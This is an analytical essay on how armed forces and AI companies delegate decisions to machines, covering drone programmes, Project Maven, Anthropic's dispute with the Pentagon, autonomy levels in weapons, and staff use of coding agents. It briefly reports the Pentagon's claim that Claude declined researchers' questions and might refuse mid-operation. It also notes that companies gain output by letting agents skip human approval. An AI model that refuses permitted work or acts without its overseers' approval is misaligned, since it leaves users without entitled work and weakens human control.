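Two officers writing in War Room think the Air Force took over the Predator drone programme mainly because it feared losing a mission. The service sent no pilots to the drone's first combat deployment in 1995, which Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew. When Navy officers later briefed the general in charge of Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's combat aircraft, his staff of fighter, bomber and spy-plane pilots greeted the drone with "scoffing laughs". The two officers see the same fear behind the Air Force's sudden interest in ballistic missiles after Sputnik, and behind its decision to build the A-10 when the Army was planning an attack helicopter.

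The story of the laughter comes from a book by the journalist Richard Whittle, whose work also supports the opposite view. The foreword to his *Predator's Big Safari* (2011) draws on his interviews to describe an Air Force that was good at buying things quickly and had many officers championing the drone. Those officers did champion it, although the book's publisher belongs to the Air Force Association, which exists to promote the service.

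Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote her doctoral thesis on the Air Force's Predator programme. She concludes that competing cultural norms explain the service's "uneven and halting approach" to the drone. On this view, the Air Force had no single culture for or against drones. Her later study with Grissom and Mueller, *Innovation in the United States Air Force* (2016), examines how the service came to arm the aircraft. The table combines that study with the account in War Room.

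| Period | Who pushed the Predator forward | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, Bosnia | General Michael Ryan, who ran the air campaign, used drones in place of crewed aircraft whenever he could | The Air Force sent no pilots to the first deployment |
| 1996 to 1997 | General Ronald Fogleman, the chief of staff, won control of the programme | Air Combat Command's staff mocked the aircraft |
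| 1999, Kosovo | General John Jumper, the commander in Europe, had a laser fitted to mark targets for other aircraft | Air Combat Command declined to fly it, and removed the laser after the war |
| 2000, Afghanistan | Ryan, now chief of staff, found a colonel to run the unarmed Predator flights that supported the CIA's search for Osama bin Laden | Air Combat Command and the Air Staff turned the mission down |
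| 2000 to 2001 | Jumper, now head of Air Combat Command, ordered a missile test within three months | Lawyers, a treaty review, and a dispute between the CIA and the Pentagon over who would fire |

The reasons people gave in 1999 for not using the Predator fitted with a laser were mundane. The squadron's commander wouldn't fly the modified aircraft because it had no proper technical manuals, and headquarters officials had no budget line for the laser. Yet the need for it was obvious. Without a laser, staff on the ground had to describe targets over the radio, and an A-10 pilot at 20,000 feet might hear that a tank was in the woods near a dirt road while seeing dozens of woods and dirt roads below.

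*Expert Commentary*, an article in Inside Unmanned Systems by a former military intelligence officer, helps explain this. People who need a drone's pictures want to get the job done, while aviators also want it done safely and respect checklists because of a century of crashes. Refusing to fly without manuals would be normal for aviators even if they had nothing against drones. The article adds that the Predator's accident rate fell from nine times that of the F-16 to about the same within roughly a year, once the Air Force began investigating its crashes as seriously as those of other aircraft. The article gives no source for this, and the rate would probably have fallen anyway as crews gained experience, but aviators' caution may well have improved the Predator even though it made them slow to accept it.

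Jumper's move to Air Combat Command in 2000 is a small natural test, because the leader changed while most of the staff and procedures stayed the same. He had the laser put back and scolded the officials who had removed it. But even under Jumper, the drone's most powerful supporter, the command still refused the CIA's request, citing technical risk. The Predator did have trouble in bad weather, so the refusal suggests caution more than contempt.

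Grissom and colleagues attribute much of the delay in arming the Predator to organisation. The Air Force had the aircraft and understood the problem of hitting a target before it moved, but it had no way to connect its project with the White House's search for bin Laden. The original schedule would have produced an armed Predator in 2004. Work sped up only in the summer of 2000, about when the CIA and the White House asked for help, and Congress later bought more Predators than the Air Force requested. Culture probably explains the mockery and part of the slow start. The rest of the delay seems to have more to do with manuals, budgets and lawyers, and with the lack of a customer who needed the aircraft urgently.

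### How a strike drone became a tanker

The US Navy has accepted an uncrewed aircraft on its carriers, but for refuelling, a job its pilots didn't want. In the 2000s it worked with the Air Force on experimental drones that could attack defended targets. The Air Force left the joint programme in 2006, and the Navy continued with the X-47B, which became the first drone to land itself on a carrier. According to *Winged Luddites* in War on the Rocks, the X-47B landed so precisely that repeated landings dented the armoured deck. The Navy planned to follow it with a drone for surveillance and strike, but in 2016 it switched to the tanker now called the MQ-25, whose initial version carries no weapons.

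*Winged Luddites* accuses naval aviators of protecting their place at the centre of the carrier. It notes that aviators held 26 percent of the Navy's flag posts in 2015 and later commanded five of its nine carrier strike groups. It argues that a strike drone could have reached targets more than 1,000 nautical miles away, whereas a carrier's jets, even with the tanker's help, have a shorter range than China's anti-ship missiles. The commentator in Inside Unmanned Systems suspects that naval aviators had seen drones displace Air Force fighter squadrons and didn't want the same to happen to them.

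Neither piece has direct evidence of motive. Aviators held only a quarter of the flag posts, and they would naturally command ships full of aircraft. *Winged Luddites* quotes a Boeing employee who said the company's drone lost support because it might have been good enough to hurt sales of the F-35 fighter, but Boeing had a commercial interest in the drone. The commentator had consulted on Boeing's design for the strike drone.

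The Navy gave practical reasons for choosing a tanker. Its Super Hornet fighters were spending 20 to 30 percent of their sorties refuelling other aircraft. Vice Admiral Mike Shoemaker, who then led the naval air forces, said in 2017 that the MQ-25 would extend the air wing's reach by 300 or 400 miles. A tanker was also a simpler machine to start with, because it doesn't need to hide from radar or find targets. Officials above the aviators also shaped the decision. USNI News reported in February 2016 that the Pentagon had directed the Navy to convert the strike programme into a tanker and to buy more Super Hornets at the same time. The aviators would have welcomed the extra fighters.

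The contrast with the Navy's surface officers is a better clue that the aviators' attitude made a difference. Surface officers flew the Pioneer drone from the battleship Iowa in 1986 and later adopted an uncrewed helicopter, long before the aviators had a drone of their own. Both groups served in the same navy for the same pay. But a drone gave a ship's captain a view over the horizon that he had previously relied on others for, and it threatened nobody's role on his ship, so self-interest could explain the contrast as well as culture can.

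The aviators' behaviour after the MQ-25 enters service should tell us more about their motives. If they were only being cautious, they should press for armed versions once the tanker has proved itself. Caution will be a poor explanation if the tanker works well and the Navy still finds no use for an armed one. Navy leaders have told Congress that reconnaissance equipment and weapons are possible later, but in 2022 they expected deliveries of the basic aircraft to take up to 12 years. They also planned to have the first ones ready by 2025, but have since delayed that date.

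### Google and Project Maven

AI companies want their employees to use AI at work, and some evaluate them on it. Employees' objections have been to supplying AI for use in weapons. This isn't occupational resistance, because an engineer who refuses to write targeting software isn't protecting their own job. If the software puts anyone's job at risk, it is an intelligence analyst's or a soldier's.

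The best-known protest took place at Google in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to use software to identify vehicles and people in drone video, and Google was supplying some of the tools. In April the New York Times published a letter in which employees told their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war. About 4,000 people eventually signed it, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, and Maven is still in use.

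The Google staff who protested against Maven objected on moral grounds and wanted the company to promise never to build technology for warfare. Google had assured them that the software only flagged images for people to review. That is decision support, the second of the five levels of automation, so they were not objecting to a machine that chose its own targets. Errors were not their main concern either, since more accurate software would have made Maven more useful in war.

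Google kept its promise for less than seven years, dropping the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) lists it among four AI companies with close ties to the military. The signatories were only about one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company. They seem to have had unusual leverage for a while because skilled engineers were hard to replace, but that leverage doesn't show that everyone at the company took their view for granted. Microsoft staff protested in 2019 against supplying headsets to the Army, but the company kept the contract.

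### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic itself rejected a request from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove its limits on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon already used Claude on classified systems and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

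He did so under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the first law requires a hostile motive, which neither court found, and that the Washington majority held that the second does not.

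Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not ruled, and Morse thought it would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude, a plan Vincent reported in September (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

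Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. That offer is what one would expect from a company with a real concern about performance, and it is quite unlike the Google letter. Anthropic bans domestic surveillance for a different reason. It calls such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and a more accurate model would make the violation worse.

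The Pentagon also argues from reliability, but it fears that the machine will refuse to act. The appeals court's majority worried about models shutting down mid-operation. According to Steptoe, the government had shown that Claude once declined to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, complaining on CNBC in November that the terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic describes, so the sides disagree about what the company has refused.

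A comparison with OpenAI suggests that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic isn't only about the ban on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions, not make them alone. The dispute therefore looks partly like a contest over jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, about whether the supplier or the military decides what a machine may do.

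Commercial judgement is harder to rule out. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it has kept to its position for months since learning of the losses, which is better evidence of conviction than the original refusal. But a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff, and a failed weapon could badly damage the company. Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

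Some people who don't work at Anthropic share at least some of its position. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, the former defence secretary and CIA director, backed its request for a rehearing, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Supporting a rehearing doesn't commit them to Anthropic's view of weapons, although the theologians said its stance conforms with Catholic teaching.

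It is not yet known whether the refusal is part of Anthropic's culture, because its founders, who started the company in 2021, still run it. Doubts about reliability explain its position on weapons, and ethics explains its position on surveillance, so culture isn't needed to explain either. Google's ban lasted almost seven years. Anthropic now has outside shareholders who may want the military's business, and in time it will have new leaders. If it still refuses then, even with more reliable models, culture will be a much more plausible explanation.

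## How much armed forces have handed over, and where they stop

In late 2026 armed forces let some machines steer, navigate and shoot down incoming missiles, but most forces still want a person to approve an attack on anything else. The table gives the highest level of autonomy that public accounts support for each task, on the five-level scale where a person must approve the machine's action at level 3 and can only veto it at level 4. The levels are estimates, because armed forces seldom publish who can stop a machine's action.

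| Task | Level | Example | What mostly keeps it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying and manoeuvre | 4, in tests | The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, works out its own manoeuvres from a pilot's broad orders | Capability: the software is still in development |
| Navigation | 5, for short stretches | Ukrainian attack drones that software steers to a target the pilot has chosen | Capability: most drones still need a radio link |
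| Sensing | 2 | Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, analyses live drone video for its users | Capability |
| Finding and ranking targets | 2 or 3 | The Maven Smart System, which American forces used against Iran | Policy, and doubts about the data |
| Air defence | 4 | Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Justified distrust: it could hit friendly aircraft |
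| Releasing weapons from aircraft | 3, in tests | The YFQ-44A fires only when a person decides | Policy |
| Command | 2 | American commanders get advice from software but answer for the attack | Law |

The last column omits occupational resistance because no good public evidence shows that it keeps any of these tasks at their present level of automation. A decade ago, it might have been listed for landing drones. Today it is more likely to affect who supervises the machines.

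### Guidance software in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that jamming, hills and distance can cut, and most of those that lose it crash or drift off course, according to CSIS. Guidance software helps close to the ground and close to the enemy, where the link is most likely to fail. The pilot brings the drone within sight of a target and marks it on the screen, and the software follows the marked object and steers the rest of the way. If the link fails during that last stretch, nobody can intervene. The steering is then at level 5, although a person chose the target.

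Pilots have little reason to resist this, because the usual alternative is a wasted drone. Drone piloting in Ukraine is also a new occupation, so pilots have no older way of flying to defend. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and a single strike takes three to six people, so CSIS considers software the only way to keep up.

Rewards probably also push units towards automated guidance. Since 2024 the Ukrainian government has given units points, which they can spend on new drones, for hits they confirm on video. Units earn points whether a pilot or a program steered the drone for the last few hundred metres, so the scheme gives nobody a reason to prefer steering by hand. It is unknown whether the scheme made units adopt automated guidance sooner, because jamming would have pushed them towards it anyway.

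CSIS says that no country has fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find its target and choose how to strike it. Russia has come closest, with its V2U drone. But CSIS later says in the same report that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. The first statement seems safer to rely on because it is more specific, and the second comes in a passage urging the United States to experiment sooner. If the V2U does pick its own targets, it is the clearest known case of an armed force crossing the decision boundary in an attack.

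Both countries also use software to coordinate their drones. Ukrainian units use Delta to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and share video. CSIS reports that Russia shelved a twenty-year-old plan for a grand command system in favour of tools that grew from requests at the front, as Delta did. Soldiers are unlikely to see a tool they asked for as a threat to their work. But they asked for help with coordination, and in a typical strike on either side a commander still decides whether to attack.

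### Air defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, and the crew can only stop the gun. The Navy accepted level 4 for this defensive task long before anyone proposed it for attacks. A missile seconds away leaves no time for approval, and no gunner could reliably hit one by hand, so people could not have kept the task.

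The U.S. Department of Defense exempts supervised defences of ships and bases like this one from the special approval it requires for most other autonomous weapons. The remaining veto gives the crew a chance to stop the system when it misidentifies a target. In 2003, the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because it mistook them for enemy missiles, and a crew with better information might have stopped it. Moving to level 5 would remove that chance and save very little time.

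In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on what was slowing defences against small drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the causes as permission to connect to military networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews, but not resistance from operators. The memo sets a 10-day target for legal reviews and stops each service from repeating a safety review that another has finished, unless something important has changed. It doesn't change the rules on using the weapons.

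The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. Someone could later compare the stated reasons with how the weapons performed, which could help separate justified caution from other motives. But a reviewer who approves a bad system doesn't have to write a comparable explanation. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore approve, so the requirement could discourage sound objections as well as poor ones.

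### The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly beside crewed fighters. They would carry extra weapons and sensors and take risks that pilots would otherwise face. The service expected resistance from its own people. In September 2022 Andrew Hunter, then its head of acquisition, said that overcoming cultural barriers took strong support from leaders, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*.

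By 2026 the programme was moving quickly. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that in February an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an uncrewed jet, through waypoints, patrols and simulated engagements. In April an Air Combat Command unit finished an exercise with the YFQ-44A alongside the test force. The exercise was meant to let operators shape tactics early, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). It also gave those operators, who have a stake in the result, more influence over how the aircraft would fight.

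On 17 June the Air Force awarded the first production contracts, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A (designated YFQ-44A as a prototype). Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that this was four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force is buying the software separately. It chose six companies eligible to supply it over six years, picked three of them to compete directly in the first of two six-month rounds, and plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. Because the government owns the underlying design, it can move software from one aircraft to another.

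The payment terms give the software's users unusual power. A company earns its full licence fee only if its software provides a capability that fits the force's needs and feedback. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for software that fails in practice. But pilots who dislike a program because it does too much by itself could say that it doesn't meet their needs, and the supplier would then have a financial reason to make it less autonomous. The Air Force could guard against this by asking for feedback on measured results as well as preferences.

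When the Air Force announced the contracts, it expected to have more than 150 of these aircraft ready for combat by the end of the decade. In October it was aiming for 500 by 2032, on the way to a fleet of 1,000. If both plans hold, it will have to add as many as 350 more in about two years, so the later target depends heavily on production that hasn't started. Few exist today, and that wouldn't change quickly even if pilots fully supported them.

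In July, the uncrewed YFQ-44A jet fired a missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon remains exclusively with a human operator, which puts the aircraft at level 3. In the same announcement, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot sets. These statements are consistent if the pilot orders each shot and the machine handles the steps that follow. If "limits" came to mean an area and a type of target, with the aircraft choosing the moment, the pilot would have approved a set of possible shots in advance, and the boundary between the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's would be much harder to locate.

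In October, the F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov. The flight showed that a fighter pilot can direct one such jet, but it is harder to say whether a pilot could direct several while also flying a fighter, possibly in combat.

### Does the quarterback have to be a fighter pilot?

The Air Force calls the F-22 pilot a "quarterback", after the player who directs an American football team's attack. The role makes good operational sense. If a person must decide on every shot, an uncrewed aircraft needs a link to that person, and a short-range link to a nearby fighter should be harder to jam than one that runs through a satellite. The fighter pilot can also see how the battle is changing, while a controller on another continent might learn of it late or lose contact.

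These reasons support having somebody nearby, but that person needn't be a fighter pilot. Australia's MQ-28, a similar uncrewed jet, has fired a real missile at a target while operating with Super Hornet fighters, but the crew of an E-7, a large radar aircraft, held what an Australian air marshal called custodianship of the MQ-28. According to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, the E-7 handed over the target before the MQ-28 received commands to engage and fire. An E-7 has operators who don't have to fly it, so they should have more attention to spare. However, it is big and slow, and an enemy would want to shoot it down. Neither Boeing nor the Australian government has released the full control arrangements, so it's unclear who could have stopped the shot.

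American tests also suggest that the controller doesn't always have to be close by. Military Times reported in July that one of the new jets had completed a strike on a simulated target beyond line of sight, though this may not work against an enemy who jams satellites.

The best evidence against occupational resistance comes from Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden. He told a meeting in July 2026 that he had once asked an Air Combat Command group developing tactics for the uncrewed jets why there wasn't more resistance. A young fighter pilot answered, "Sir, these things are going to save our lives." Kendall added that in simulations, pilots who had the jets were beating those who didn't, without losing any crewed fighters.

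The pilot's answer is credible because the danger to pilots is real. Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, and rescuing its two crew took 155 aircraft, by CSIS's count. But the answer came from one pilot, in a group whose job was to make the new aircraft work, and the man who retold it had run the service that was developing them. It is also what one would expect from someone whose career the new aircraft help, since the pilot stays in the lead and an uncrewed aircraft takes the first missile. Fighter pilots might react differently to a proposal to control the uncrewed jets from an E-7 and buy fewer fighters.

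Kendall wasn't sure that resistance was over. He worried that the Air Force would use early setbacks in its large exercises as an excuse to "retreat". He wanted to build trust through simulators, where pilots can repeat a battle many more times than in the air.

The simulations he described also don't settle who should be in charge. They compared fighters with and without uncrewed jets, so they measured the value of the jets. Testing the quarterback role would mean flying the same mission with the person in charge in a fighter, in a radar aircraft and on the ground, first with clear radio links and then under jamming. If the fighter pilot did better only under jamming, the role would be needed in those battles, but keeping it in others would be a matter of habit.

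The Air Force may never run that comparison, because it designed the aircraft to accompany fighters. A preference for keeping a pilot at the centre could have shaped the programme at the design stage, and nobody would have had to refuse anything later. But the service also has hundreds of fighters that will fly for decades, and making them more effective is a reasonable aim whoever proposes it. On present evidence, having a pilot act as quarterback looks like a sound first use of the aircraft, and it also suits the people who run the Air Force.

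Robotics officers on the ground may soon compete with fighter pilots in the air for the job of directing uncrewed jets. Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the organisers planned to give the services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December and want the command working by October 2027. The Army has separately ordered an expansion of its robotics career fields, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This is close to what Rosen says produces lasting change, a path to promotion for the people who take up the new way of fighting. A robotics officer who could aim for a general's post would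 have as much interest in directing the jets as a fighter pilot has.

The command may not get that far. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with dedicated career fields, but the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled problems, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president can set up a command without new legislation, though the wider budget powers Hegseth wants may require it.

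### Choosing targets in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System grew out of the project that Google's staff protested against in 2018. It combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders find targets and decide which to strike first. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026.

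That rate is one target every 86 seconds, but people could still have checked each target if enough of them shared the work. If 100 officers had worked 12-hour shifts, each would have had ten targets and more than an hour for each one. Ten officers would have had about seven minutes per target. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of people who reviewed the list, which matters as much as the number of strikes.

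One strike hit a school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and killed an estimated 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

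The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself (republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Anthropic's Claude was among the AI tools available for operations against Iran. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, but he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). His statement therefore describes the rules and can't confirm what happened that day.

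Officials have said that people approved the strikes, but not how. It would help to know how long each approval took, what the officer could see apart from the software's recommendation, and how often officers rejected a recommendation. A high approval rate could mean that the software's list is excellent or that officers have stopped reading it. Investigators could tell the difference by adding known errors to a training version of the list and counting how many the officers caught.

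More time would not have helped if the main fault was old intelligence. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated file will reach the same wrong answer, however carefully they read it, so more human work does not always increase safety. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might reduce such errors, for example a program that compares each target with public maps and flags anything odd for a person to examine. Such a program could flag a school that appears on a public map next to a military target.

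There is no sign that targeting officers resisted Maven to protect their jobs. The worry is instead that commanders under pressure relied on software before anyone knew how well people could check it. A GAO report suggests that such checks are often weak. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage, but an official in charge of a targeting tool should know whether anyone will monitor it.

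Military doctrine is moving further in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly approved new principles for choosing targets. They say that a person currently initiates each action, and anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which is a move from level 3 to level 4. The principles say the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but they also warn against relying on AI without human oversight and leave commanders responsible for following the law of war.

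### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that weapons leave room for human judgment and that senior officials review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before the military develops or fields them. Officials often say that American policy also requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a weapon can attack, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive contains no such rule. The policy can therefore allow a weapon that selects its own targets if it passes the review.

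Few weapons operate fully autonomously, but Just Security reports that some existing ones already can, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A new instruction could therefore make those weapons fully autonomous in a day, with no improvement in technology. Whether the present caution is justified depends on how often they would hit the wrong target, and there are no public figures on that.

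A revised directive may be coming. In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and that period ended in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted at the time. Three months later, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The order is ambiguous about the direction of any change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes both a push to adopt AI faster and a call for systems that people can control and clear lines of accountability.

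Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, warning that a hurried update could endanger American and allied troops, especially if it shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026). His caution is justified, and he is outside the occupations involved, although he belongs to the party opposed to the president. Experts quoted by Small Wars Journal raised the more basic problem that the executive branch can waive or reinterpret a directive without asking Congress, so the safeguard depends on how much the current leadership wants to keep it.

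Other militaries use wording that is just as flexible. Britain's armed forces work to a standard of "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. Broader British policy also refers to meaningful human control, which sounds stricter, but lets context determine how people should be involved. An officer could defend level 3 or level 4 under any of these phrases.

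### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to set one limit on military AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports two versions of his statement. One covers any military decision that AI makes. Under the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

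The broad version would require a person to have a part in every shot, which would rule out Phalanx in its automatic mode unless switching it on counts as involvement. The narrow version would allow a general to order an attack and leave machines to choose every target. It would require neither side to change anything, because no country has handed the decision to start a major operation to a machine.

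China's account is vaguer still. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The article quotes nothing from Xinhua about weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A rule that a human must be involved would not prevent this, because the commander would still be approving each recommendation.

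Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be hard because, while inspectors can count missiles, a jet that needs a pilot's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update just before a war.

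## How much AI companies have handed over, and where they stop

In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers and researchers used the company's Claude models in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. The figures come from Anthropic's (2025) survey of 132 staff, 53 of whom it also interviewed. Some respondents may have counted only work that needed no checking as fully delegated, while others may have included work that needed a quick look. Either way, most of them supervised Claude closely.

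Anthropic staff gave Claude work that was easy to check, unimportant or dull. They kept high-level design and decisions that called for "taste", meaning judgement that is hard to put into rules. Many said the boundary between the two kept shifting, and the company's records suggest the same. Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025 of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code. Between those months, the share that involved designing or planning code rose from 1 percent to 9.9 percent, and the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 in the average transcript. Staff may still have made the design decisions, though, because they could ask for a plan without accepting it.

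The survey wasn't anonymous, and about half of the respondents had answered an open invitation on the company's chat system, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Both factors would tend to make people report more delegation, so the low figure is more believable than the staff's estimate that Claude made them 50 percent more productive.

### Agents that spend most of their time waiting

Anthropic published a second study of its staff, *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, in October 2026. Nathan Wilmers of MIT and three co-authors used employment records, usage data, surveys and 17 interviews. They found that agents' working hours passed those of staff in March 2026. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. In the research departments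 the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Anthropic assumes that people work 40 hours a week. It counts agent hours by adding up the running time of every agent and subagent (an agent that another agent starts), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An engineer who keeps six agents busy for 40 hours therefore has a ratio of six agent hours to one human hour, even if five of the agents produce nothing useful. If the engineer actually works 60 hours that week, the same 240 agent hours come to four per human hour.

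Nor do the hours show who decided anything. An agent could run for days on an experiment whose every detail a person had specified.

In the study's interactive sessions, where a person and an agent take turns, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for the person's next instruction. For a 100-minute session in which the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80, the table shows how much faster the same work would go if one part of the session changed.

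| Change | Time for the same work | Output per hour, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works twice as fast | 90 minutes | 1.1 times |
| The person replies twice as fast | 60 minutes | 1.7 times |
| The agent never has to wait | 20 minutes | 5 times |

Removing waits could bring at most a fivefold gain, because the agent would then be working the whole time. That figure assumes the agent's work would be just as useful without the pauses. But people use some of that time to read results and work out what to ask for next, so an agent that never waited might do more of the wrong thing. The figure also assumes enough computing power and worthwhile work to keep every agent busy.

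The calculation also treats each session separately. An engineer with five such sessions open has, on average, one agent working at any moment and may never be idle. The agents are then waiting for the engineer, and they will wait less only if the engineer reads less or lets them make more decisions.

In the example, doubling the agent's speed raises output by 11 percent, while halving the time people take to reply raises it by 67 percent. This gives a company a strong reason to cross the decision boundary, after which the agent can act without a person's approval unless someone vetoes it. Skipping approval would raise output just as much if the agent's work were unsafe.

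Managing agents, which includes writing their instructions, has also become a larger part of the work, rising from 10 to 22 percent of interactive sessions, according to Inc. Russia. Even an employee in a non-technical department would need more than half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so people must already be leaving some of it unread or trusting a summary. Time in meetings rose by 20 percent, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, though meetings tend to increase in any company that grows this quickly.

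The evidence that this activity is productive is mixed. The number of changes each engineer saved to the company's code rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. The researchers followed 192 engineers who took up coding agents and 74 who didn't, and found that the first group's output of code rose sharply after they began using agents. But the engineers chose whether to use agents, and those with ambitious projects may have had more reason to. On several measures, agents' code did not need correcting or deleting more often than people's. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence that the code was worth writing.

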